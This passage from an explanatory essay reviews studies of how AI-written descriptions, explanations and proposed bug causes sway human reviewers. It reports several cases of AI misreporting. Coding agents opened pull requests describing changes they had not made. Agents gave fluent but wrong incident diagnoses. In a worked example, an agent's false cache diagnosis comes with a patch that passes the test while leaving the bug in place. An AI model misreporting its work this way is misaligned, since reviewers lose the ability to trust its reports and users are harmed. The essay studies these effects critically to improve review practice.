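| Mistake in an unusual case | 10 of 22 / 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 / 16 of 25 |

Of the developers who saw the comment about a missing value, 62% found the second instance of the problem, compared with 12% of those who saw no comment. Developers don't usually check for missing values in a review, because they expect the calling code to have done so. The comment about an unusual case made no clear difference, perhaps because developers look for such cases anyway.

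Spadini and colleagues found no significant evidence that comments distracted people from other bugs, and conclude that teams have no reason to hide earlier comments. The finding is accurate, but the experiment was too small to rule out distraction. Across both changes, 63% of developers who saw a comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of those who didn't see one. That gap could easily be due to chance, or the comments could have distracted some developers.

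The two experiments are compatible. Spadini and colleagues showed people a single true comment, which nobody would mistake for a complete review. A list of nine issues from an AI looks much more like a complete review, and may lead reviewers to assume that someone has already searched the rest of the code. These studies didn't test that difference directly, but it suggests that short, specific warnings could be useful. For example, a true comment that a slice with `-0` returns the whole list could help a reviewer find the same mistake in another function.

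### What reviewers say and what they do

Reviewers say they are careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Almost 65% reported less initial trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

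They also named different kinds of evidence for human-written and AI-written requests. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough, 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases for human-written requests and 55.2% for AI-written ones. The share choosing tests that cover the risky behaviour fell from 41.0% to 23.8%. For human-written requests, 15.9% chose an explanation from the author. For AI-written requests, 8.8% chose the description or an explanation from the person who had prompted the AI, though this decrease could be due to chance (p = .074).

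The respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. For human-written requests, understanding the change's purpose from its description came first on average, and running the code came seventh. For AI-written requests, understanding the purpose from the description fell to fourth, and running the code rose to fifth. Several respondents said that generated tests and descriptions also need checking, and one wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

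If reviewers did all this, a wrong sentence in a description would do little damage. But a survey only captures influences that people notice and are willing to admit. A reviewer who never thinks to test n = 0 because the description already covers that case may sincerely say that they relied on their own reasoning.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each part appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so differences in code quality couldn't explain the results.

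Participants spent more time looking at labelled code. The difference was negligible for a simple block of a few lines, but for one 25-line block it was about 15 seconds, or 60%. Many participants said that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not reflect this. People's eyes make shorter jumps when they read closely than when they skim, and the jumps were practically the same length with and without the label.

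Longer viewing without shorter jumps might still be useful, for instance if people reread a difficult part. The experiment can't show whether it was, because Khojah and colleagues put faults in the code but didn't score whether anyone found them. When judging assertions, people took longer when they caught an incorrect one but also when they read a comment that didn't help them, which suggests that extra time sometimes accompanies better judgements and sometimes doesn't.

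Besides the word "AI", the label showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they had used the prompt. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth to check the code against it. Others used it as documentation to help them understand the code. Part of the additional viewing time may therefore have come from using the prompt rather than from distrust of AI. Because a prompt describes what someone wanted and not why the code achieves it, it may be safer to show reviewers than a rationale, though the experiment had no condition with the "AI" label alone for comparison.

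The survey and the eye-tracking study conflict less than they may seem to. Survey respondents said they would inspect tests and run the code, but Khojah and colleagues deliberately supplied no tests, so their participants had to rely mainly on reading. The two studies also involved different people and very different amounts of code. Still, the comparison suggests that reviewers' own reports of thoroughness are a weak substitute for measuring which faults they catch.

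An AI label by itself is probably also not enough to protect reviewers from a misleading description. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the label had no supported effect on how often reviewers rejected code, although it should have increased rejections if most reviewers trust AI-written code less. Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller studies with different results. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when a label attributed the changes to a machine, in that case an older automatic repair tool. In the other, 28 participants put more effort into some kinds of checking when they knew that a language model had written the code.

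### When the description doesn't match the code

In an observational study of real GitHub pull requests by AI agents, Gong and colleagues found that the description clearly mismatched the code in only 1.7% of cases. Projects accepted a far smaller share of these requests than of the others. The rates differed greatly between agents.

| Agent | Requests with a clear mismatch | Accepted, clear mismatch | Accepted, all others |
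|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

More than half of the mismatched requests came from Copilot, whose requests had a low acceptance rate even when the description matched. If projects had accepted each agent's mismatched requests as often as its others, they would have accepted about 69% of them. They actually accepted 28.3%, so the mix of agents explains only a small part of the gap. However, most of the remaining gap also comes from Copilot's requests. Without them, projects accepted about 62% of mismatched requests and 83% of the others. The differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code weren't statistically significant, and two of these agents had very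 few mismatches.

The lower acceptance rates suggest that reviewers notice some mismatches, but reviewers may also reject these requests for other reasons. Almost three quarters of Copilot's mismatches were descriptions of changes it hadn't made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request contains any changes at all, and to look for leftover statements that the agent is about to start work. Some of the mismatched requests were therefore probably unfinished, and a project would close an empty request regardless of its description.

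Mismatched requests also received fewer comments than the others, an average of 0.37 compared with 0.64. If reviewers had often caught false descriptions and objected to them, one might expect more comments, so it is doubtful that they did. They may have closed the requests without comment, or the agent's user may have abandoned them.

Merged requests with a mismatch took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for those without one, possibly because reviewers needed time to sort out the discrepancy. But among individual agents, the difference was significant only for Codex, at 38.6 hours compared with 5.7. Copilot's merged requests took less time if they had a mismatch, but only eight did.

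Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, and mismatched requests were still accepted less often and took longer to merge. The requests could have differed in other ways, such as whether the agent had finished its work. The study's automatic score also missed many mismatches, and in a hand-checked sample, about a quarter of the requests it flagged weren't clear mismatches.

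Projects merged 115 of the 406 mismatched requests, but the descriptions may not have misled every reviewer. A description counts as mismatched even if it is only too brief for a large change, and some reviewers may have read the code and found it sound.

Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, studied the style of descriptions in a larger set of 33,596 requests from the same source, but did not check whether the descriptions were true. Codex used more headings and lists than the other agents, and projects merged 82.6% of its requests. Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code blocks, and projects merged 43.0% of its requests. Watanabe and colleagues do not claim that description style caused this difference, which could also reflect Codex's smaller changes or possible differences in the tasks and projects the agents worked on.

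The timing is another reason for caution. Of the Codex requests that people merged or closed, half were resolved within about 0.02 hours, or little more than a minute. Hardly anyone could have compared a description with the code in that time. Some users may have read the code before they let the agent open the request, and others may not have read it at all. In either case, the description on GitHub probably had little to do with the decision. To learn how descriptions affect its own reviewers, a team would have to show them the same change with different descriptions, as Kaufman and colleagues did with comments. It would also have to include some changes it knows to be faulty.

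## Debugging from a proposed cause

A programmer who is debugging already knows that something is wrong and has to find the cause, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether a change has anything wrong with it. An AI model can help with debugging by proposing a cause, but a wrong proposal can lead the programmer to search the wrong part of the code. A programmer who rejects the proposal still has to find the real cause. One who accepts it may waste time and may also make a change that removes the symptom but leaves the bug in place.

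*Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) describes a developer who was live-streaming his work on a face-detection program. He spent about 20 minutes trying causes suggested on Stack Overflow, such as typing mistakes and the wrong compiler, but none of them was right. Two viewers then suggested that he had linked a library incorrectly, which helped him find the relevant instructions and fix the problem.

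### Fault, error and failure

Software engineers describe a bug as a chain. A fault is a mistake in the code, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces when the program runs, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that someone sees. ("Error" has a broader meaning in "error attribution", which covers blame for any link in the chain.) In the activity log, the fault is the slice `entries[-n:]`. When n = 0, the error is that the program holds a list of every entry instead of an empty list. The failure occurs when the page displays that list. When n = 5, the same line causes no error, so the fault can go unnoticed for months.

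*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) says that an explanation of a failure should identify the code and conditions that produced it, and what would have to change for the failure to disappear. A proposed cause can fall short by naming code that had no part in the failure, naming the right line but the wrong conditions, or presenting a later step in the causal chain as the first. For example, "The page displays entries that it should hide" is true, but it only restates the failure.

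### What happens when the proposed cause is wrong

Researchers studied imperfect debugging aids before programmers had AI agents. Parnin and Orso (2011) studied ranked lists of suspect lines, and Tao and colleagues (2014) studied good and bad patches. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) reported that people failed to find defects in machine-learning models when given feature attributions, which show how much each part of an input influenced the output.

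Alaboudi and LaToza directly tested how proposed causes affect debugging. Their 20 participants were graduate students, many of whom also worked as developers. Each debugged three small web programs and wrote down what they thought the cause was as they worked. Without help, only 3 of their 27 initial ideas were correct, and 15 of 38 were correct by the end. A wrong suggestion may therefore often replace another wrong idea, which limits the damage it can do.

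For each program, participants received no help, two suspect locations in the code, or two possible causes. In each pair, the first item was wrong and the second was right. Participants fixed 11 of 20 bugs without help, 13 of 20 with locations and 16 of 20 with causes. Alaboudi and LaToza say that people who received causes were six times more likely to succeed, but that figure is a ratio of odds after statistical adjustment. The success rate was 80% with causes and 55% without help.

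Each proposed cause came with a way to test it. In one program, the code treated a collection of page elements as a single element. The wrong suggestion attributed the bug to the style property that makes an element visible and included an instruction to check it, which participants could do in a moment. Participants also had a correct suggestion available. No group saw a wrong cause by itself, so the experiment can't show how much harm one would do without a test or a correct alternative.

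A proposed cause can also be wrong in detail and still point to the right area. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes a tool that diagnoses bugs in transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. In a study of the tool, 21 people chose repairs for four real bugs, two with its diagnosis and two without. For three of the bugs, the tool had identified the right component but the wrong cause. For example, it correctly traced one bug to the model's cache but attributed it to how the cache discards outdated data, when the real problem was that new data arrived too late.

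People chose the correct repair for these three bugs in 16 of 30 cases without the diagnosis and 26 of 33 with it. The difference is about two standard errors, or somewhat less if each person's answers tend to be similar. Naming the wrong cause may have done some harm that was outweighed by naming the right component, but the study can't separate the two effects because nobody saw a diagnosis that named only the component. Participants also weren't asked what they thought the cause was. A diagnosis that names the wrong component could have a very different effect.

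### Clearer messages about the wrong line

An error message is often the first proposed cause that a programmer sees. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) had 103 people try to fix one of four short Python programs in up to three attempts. Some saw Python's own error message, and others saw a language model's rewrite, either short and practical or longer and more explanatory. People rated the rewrites more favourably, especially the short ones, which they found clearer and less demanding. But the rewrites did not significantly increase the number of people who fixed the program or reduce the time they took.

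The published percentages imply that 21 of 35 people (60%) succeeded with Python's message, 25 of 35 (71%) with the short rewrite and 24 of 33 (73%) with the longer one. Differences of 11 to 13 points would be useful if real, but with groups this small they are only about one standard error. The experiment therefore does not show whether clearer messages help people debug.

For one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewrites identified the right one. Only 3 of the 9 people who saw Python's message fixed this program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewrite. The success rates for the other three programs were much closer, at 18 of 26 with Python's message and 38 of 51 with a rewrite. Nine people are too few to settle anything, but we would expect this pattern if pointing to the right line matters more than clear wording.

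*Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 31 developers, who read AI explanations of ten failed automated runs, such as builds and tests. The developers agreed in 78.4% of their responses that the explanation accurately diagnosed the failure. That figure measures only how plausible the developers found the explanations, because they didn't have to fix anything.

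### The missing experiment on misattribution

A limited search found no experiment in which researchers gave programmers the same bug with a true proposed cause, a false one or none, and then asked what caused the failure. Researchers would need that comparison to find out whether a wrong rationale makes programmers blame the wrong fault.

Asking people to name the cause of a failure would be feasible. *Causal Testing* (2018) reports a study in which 39 participants, mostly students, answered the question "What caused Test X to fail?" An answer counted as correct only if it gave the full cause, and participants who used the paper's debugging tool were right 86% of the time. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) cites a finding by Böhme and colleagues that developers give essentially the same explanation for an error, so scoring such answers also seems reasonable.

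The most useful measure would be how much more often people name a false cause when they have been shown it than when they have not. If 10% of programmers blame the cache without prompting and 40% do so after reading that the cache was out of date, the rationale has misled about 30 in every 100. Counting wrong answers without separating them by cause would miss this, since many people who blame the cache might otherwise have blamed another wrong cause.

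Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that fluent wrong rationales cause misattribution is plausible but unproven. The automation-bias experiments support it indirectly, because some clinicians abandoned correct judgements after wrong advice. Tests of AI models also provide some evidence. Porbeck and colleagues had models repair 12 bugs with and without explanations the models had written, and the lowest-scoring explanations sometimes led to fewer successful repairs than no explanation. But debugging provides feedback that a diagnosis on paper doesn't. A programmer who fixes the wrong thing will often see the test fail again and may then drop the proposed cause.

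### Right answers with wrong reasons

That feedback disappears when the result is right but the reason for it is wrong. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) studied this combination with 160 people, who classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants took a short test, classified 12 buildings with or without AI support, and took another test alone. They then described each style in their own words. The AI's advice was correct, but one group received explanations that linked visible features of the building to the wrong style.

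| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The results do not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's "procedural knowledge" (their ability to do the task themselves). On the final test, people who had seen incorrect explanations did worse than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .085). The group that saw incorrect explanations had still improved by 11.2 points since the first test, compared with nearly 14 points for each of the other two groups with AI support. The preprint of *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues,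 2024) treated the same p-value as support for its hypothesis, but the results section of the published version says that the data do not support it.

The evidence for two other effects is better. People who saw incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than people who saw only the advice (p = .046), but not significantly less accurately than people who had no AI support. They also did worse during the task than people who saw correct explanations (p = .021), so the incorrect explanations seem to have led some of them to reject good advice.

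Classifying buildings differs greatly from debugging, but a programmer who merges a working fix that came with a false explanation may similarly learn something wrong about the code, even though the test passes.

AI agents often find where an incident began without working out what happened. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose incidents in a ticket-booking system made up of many small services that call one another. The agents had to name the service where the trouble began and describe how it spread. Depending on the setup, they named the right service in 43% to 90% of incidents.

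Lu and colleagues gave each agent's account of how the trouble spread a score from 0 to 1, deducting for missing or false links. Even when agents had named the right service, no setup averaged more than 0.67. Using a stronger model in one setup raised the share of correctly named services from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the average score for those correct diagnoses rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. An engineer who confirms that the named service was faulty could easily assume that the rest of the account is right too. The study had no human readers, so it didn't measure how often engineers make that assumption.

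The study also shows which checks the agents skipped. The table covers 154 wrong diagnoses from one agent framework running on two models from early 2026. A single diagnosis could have several problems.

| Problem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread which service had affected which | 86% | 62% |
| Did not test a claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
| Blamed the most conspicuous anomaly | 42% | 33% |
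| Kept an early idea despite later evidence against it | 28% | 35% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |

In an incident from another system, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed the services that depended on it. The agent blamed an advertising service with erratic readings and never examined the storage machine. Comparing those readings with a normal day's would have shown that they were always erratic.

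When Lu and colleagues added instructions and tools to keep agents from skipping these checks, accuracy rose in all 14 setups they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. This suggests that skipping the checks contributed to the wrong diagnoses, at least for AI agents.

### Whom people hold responsible

Explanations might also affect where people place blame. *Unveiling the hidden layer* reports a 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in which 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. They had advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. About half of them also saw how each feature of the car had influenced the AI's estimate.

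People who found the AI's reasoning clearer also tended to consider the AI more responsible for the decision and more competent. Both views were associated with abandoning a correct judgement after wrong advice. But among people with similar views of the AI's responsibility and competence, those who found its reasoning clearer were less likely to abandon a correct judgement. In the statistical model, the paths through responsibility and competence contributed +0.22 and +0.21, and the opposing effect −0.26, so clearer reasoning was associated with slightly more overreliance overall.

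This is weak evidence that explanations cause overreliance by shifting responsibility. Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw explanations, and seeing them correlated weakly with holding the AI responsible (.10) and with abandoning correct judgements (.105). Chance alone would produce correlations that large in roughly one experiment in six or seven. People also answered the survey after the task, so some may have held the AI responsible because they had already followed it. Responsibility for a decision is also different from the cause of a bug. At most, the result suggests that a programmer who sees a diagnosis as the agent's responsibility may feel less need to check it.

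### Testing a proposed cause

Suppose a test of the activity log fails. The test creates a user with three entries, sets the history length to 3 and opens the page, which shows all three. It then changes the length to 0 and opens the page again. The page should now be empty, but it still shows three entries.

The coding agent proposes a cause: "The cache still holds the list from before the setting changed, so the page shows stale data." A cache keeps copies of earlier results to save work, and stale copies are a common source of bugs. The explanation also fits what happened, since the page shows exactly what it showed a moment earlier. The slice could instead be the cause, because it returns the whole list when n = 0. Either cause would produce the same three entries, so the failing test doesn't show which one is responsible.

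The programmer should first reproduce the failure by running the unchanged test several times and noting exactly what appears. If the test failed only half the time, it would pass three times in a row by chance one time in eight, so a useless change could look like a fix. Here the test fails every time. It also helps to try a similar case that might work. When the length changes from 3 to 2, the page correctly shows two entries, whereas a stale copy would have shown three.

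Next, the programmer reverses only the blamed factor by switching off the cache and running the test again. If stale data caused the failure, the page should now be empty, but it still shows three entries. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the cache, though the cache could still have a separate fault. The programmer then switches the cache back on and corrects only the slice, and the test passes. Making both changes at once would also have made the test pass, but wouldn't have shown which change mattered.

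A proposed cause should also predict a second symptom, preferably one that its rival doesn't. If the length changes from 1 to 0, a stale copy would show one entry and the faulty slice would show three. The page shows three, which supports the faulty slice. Finding more users who still see entries after changing the length from 3 to 0 wouldn't help distinguish the two causes, because both predict that result.

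| Check | Prediction if the cache is stale | Prediction if the slice is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the length from 3 to 2 | Three entries | Two entries | Two entries |
| Change it from 3 to 0 with the cache off | No entries | Three entries | Three entries |
| Change it from 3 to 0 with only the slice corrected | Three entries | No entries | No entries |
| Change it from 1 to 0 | One entry | Three entries | Three entries |

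A programmer who skipped these checks might go straight to the agent's patch, which runs whenever a user changes the setting:

```python
def on_setting_change(user, n):
    cache.delete((user, n))
    if n == 0:
        cache.set((user, n), [])
```

The failing test passes with this patch, but that doesn't by itself confirm the agent's diagnosis, because the patch makes two changes. It deletes a cached list, as the diagnosis would suggest, and stores an empty list for anyone who chooses 0. The programmer can try each change separately to find out whether the fix works for the stated reason. The test still fails with only the deletion but passes with only the stored empty list.

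The cache was never stale, because it keeps a separate list for each user and length. The patch works by giving the page an empty list in place of the slice's result. When that list expires, the page calls the faulty function again and shows every entry. The test ends before the list expires, so it keeps passing while users see the history they chose to hide.

These checks take a few minutes in a small program but can take much longer in a live system, where switching off a component may affect customers. A programmer who can't run them may still need to merge a patch that limits the harm. The bug report should then describe the cause as unconfirmed and name the rival explanation, so the next person to see the failure doesn't start by searching the cache.

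## Judging before reading the rationale, and hearing the case against it

A reviewer who starts with the description of the activity-log change is told that the function handles n = 0 before seeing the code, and then reads the slice with that conclusion in mind. In commit-first review, reviewers record their own judgement of the code before they see the rationale. Another option is to show the rationale alongside an argument against the output.

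### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information one receives, even if it is wrong or irrelevant. A common measure of advice's influence is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5.

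Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model to estimate what influenced pathology experts' final answers. The AI's prediction had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew when time was short. Experts did not abandon correct judgements more often under time pressure, but when they did abandon one, their final estimates were further from the truth than without time pressure. More experienced experts, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

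Giving advice equal weight can be reasonable, because someone who hears an independent estimate as good as their own should move about halfway towards it, and further if the adviser is more accurate. In experiments that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people moved only about 30% of the way on average, so a person's own first estimate can be an anchor too. The experts had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, so the study measured anchoring but did not test whether judging first reduces it.

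There are two reasons to expect that it would. Reviewers have to examine the output without the rationale, so they may notice something the rationale would have led them to overlook. They also have a record of their first judgment to compare with the rationale, and it can include doubts as well as a verdict. A reviewer of the log function might write, "Looks fine, but I'm not sure what the slice returns when n = 0." The description may then settle the reviewer's doubt, but the note still identifies a case that nobody has tested.

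### Making people think before they see the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of this idea, an experiment on cognitive forcing functions. These are changes to a procedure, such as a checklist or an enforced pause, that interrupt a quick judgement and prompt a more careful one. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

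Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs, in which they either decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to replace.

| Support | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Followed the wrong suggestion |
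|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Accuracy across all meals barely changed, so the designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop in those cases from about 72% with the immediate suggestion to about 67% with a forcing design. By this rough estimate, people with a forcing design were about 1.4 times as likely to follow a right suggestion as a wrong one, compared with about 1.1 times for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The designs therefore seem to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as making them less ready to accept suggestions in general.

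The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. The effect was also less clear for the whole decision, which included the replacement. People fully followed the AI's wrong suggestion 30% of the time with the immediate display and 26% with a forcing design, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

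Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people with a high "need for cognition" (those who enjoy mental effort) more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of whole decisions these people got right rose from 2% to 11%. For people with a low need for cognition, it rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not significant. But both groups improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at picking the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Forcing seems to have helped most people spot the AI's mistake, and the evidence that it helped one group more is weak.

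The evidence that people disliked the designs that helped them is also limited. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate display (2.95 against 2.64), but their ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. The claim rests mostly on correlations showing that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. A team that introduces commit-first review can probably expect some complaints about the extra step, but this experiment doesn't show strong resentment.

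### What a first judgement leaves unsolved

Judging first does not make people immune to bad advice. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment had all recorded an answer before they saw the AI's, and wrong advice still led them to move most of their points away from the right drug. In the dermatology experiments, whether people judged before or after seeing the advice made no clear difference to final accuracy.

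Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested other ways to help people who have already answered. Their 400 participants each answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad. One group saw it unaltered, a second saw it with a reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth group's advice gave reasons for an answer without stating the answer, so participants had to infer it.

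On the LSAT questions, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. The changes to the advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but usually also when it was right. Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio of how often people switched to right advice to how often they switched to wrong advice, much like the earlier ratio of acceptance rates. Only the reminder improved this ratio significantly, and only on the LSAT questions.

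A one-line reminder is easy to add, but that result was the only success among several comparisons, so it may be partly luck. Bo and colleagues also warn that people who see the same reminder every day will learn to ignore it. People took significantly longer to process responses that left the answer unstated. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding well.

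In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the support each person received according to how much they currently trusted the AI. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, 30 each. For every question or case, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, and learned which answers were right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

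Trust strongly predicted what people did next. When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's and the AI was wrong, the doctor switched to the AI's diagnosis 26% of the time if trust was high and 8% otherwise. When the AI was right, doctors with low trust failed to switch 68% of the time, and other doctors 40%. The researchers then gave people with trust above 8 one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, which cut overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. Showing the reasons every time helped less, and in one version of the science task it made high-trust decisions worse than showing none. In a separate test on science questions, a compulsory ten-second pause after the AI's answer also helped people whose trust was high. Showing people whose trust was low a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help them.

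These results suggest using such measures selectively, but they come from groups of only 20 to 30 people, and each comparison covers only the moments when people reported high trust. The reasons themselves could have changed how often people reached that level, so the groups may not be fully comparable. The method also depends on asking people how much they trust the AI, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust accurately from people's behaviour. A review team could more easily base the extra step on the type of change, for example by requiring a first judgement only for database code.

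### The costs of judging first

Commit-first review takes time, especially when the description is the quickest way to learn what a change is for. A team can reduce that time by showing the reviewer the original request and withholding only the argument that the code fulfils it. For the log function, the reviewer would read "return the latest n entries" but not the claim about n = 0.

A first judgement can also be wrong, and the reviewer may then defend it. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, even when their trust in the AI wasn't low, doctors who started with a wrong diagnosis didn't switch to the AI's correct one 40% of the time. This shows that the harm could be large when the AI is usually right, but it doesn't prove that writing down the first diagnosis made the doctors stubborn, because all of them did so. A private, provisional note may be easier to abandon than a verdict that colleagues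 have seen, though none of these experiments compared the two.

The procedure also offers little to someone who can't form a judgement. Before seeing any advice, participants in Bo and colleagues' study got 36% of the LSAT questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A programmer reviewing code in an unfamiliar language may do little better. An honest reviewer would then record "I can't tell", which at least marks the change for another reviewer or a test.

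### Arguments for both sides

People who can't judge an answer themselves might do better if they heard the case against it. Si and colleagues tested this in a 2023 preprint, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, in which 80 online workers checked factual claims. People worked faster with a language model's explanation of its verdict than with search results, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Contrastive explanations, which argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, reduced this overreliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results alone.

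Newer work on this question comes largely from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people or weaker models can supervise more capable AI systems. One proposal is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The method depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), debaters argued about a story that the judges couldn't read, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

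In the same research, a single model sometimes argued for an answer the experimenters had assigned to it, right or wrong. As the models became stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate, and persuasive arguments did more harm when nobody answered them.

These experiments give both sides an equal chance of being right, and the judge doesn't know which answer the AI itself prefers. Reviewers usually do know, because they have the AI's output in front of them, and they expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this less favourable situation in *Confirmation bias* (2025), with 192 people. Each person answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. They first gave their own answer and a probability that it was right. Half then read a model's arguments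 for both answers. Everyone could question a language model freely before giving a final answer, and they knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. But the arguments also made people move less towards the model's answer overall, and Recchia and colleagues found no sign that this caution depended on whether that answer was right. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate final probabilities than people who hadn't.

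The arguments therefore seem to have worked partly by making people more sceptical in general. If the model had been right 95% of the time, equally sceptical people would have had far fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake.

The transcripts suggest that opposition might be more useful if it identified a specific weakness in the case for the wrong answer. In 72 of 192 cases, people answered correctly although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model simply switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, people found such a weakness by getting the model to contradict itself, working out the answer from information they elicited from it, or both.

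Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The good results may have come largely from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

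### When an objection is worth hearing

An objection is informative if it would be less likely to appear, or less convincing, when the output was correct. "When n = 0, the slice is `entries[0:]`, which returns the whole list" is informative because a reviewer can run the function to check it. Someone could write "The function may mishandle edge cases" about nearly any function, so that objection isn't informative. The two-sided rationales in Palod and colleagues' experiment contained warnings like the second example.

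How often an AI critic objects to correct work also matters. Suppose 80 of 100 changes are correct, and the critic raises a serious-sounding objection to 90% of the incorrect changes and 60% of the correct ones. It will object to 18 incorrect changes and 48 correct ones, so nearly three quarters of its objections will be unfounded. Reviewers will waste time on good code if they take every objection seriously, but if they learn to dismiss the objections, they will miss the 18 valid ones. If the critic objected to only 10% of the correct changes, 18 of its 26 objections would be right.

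Telling a critic to argue against every output pushes it towards the first pattern. It's probably better to ask the critic to look for an input that makes the code fail, and to say so if it finds none. The experiments above didn't test that instruction with human reviewers, but it would at least make the absence of an objection somewhat informative.

### AI models as second reviewers

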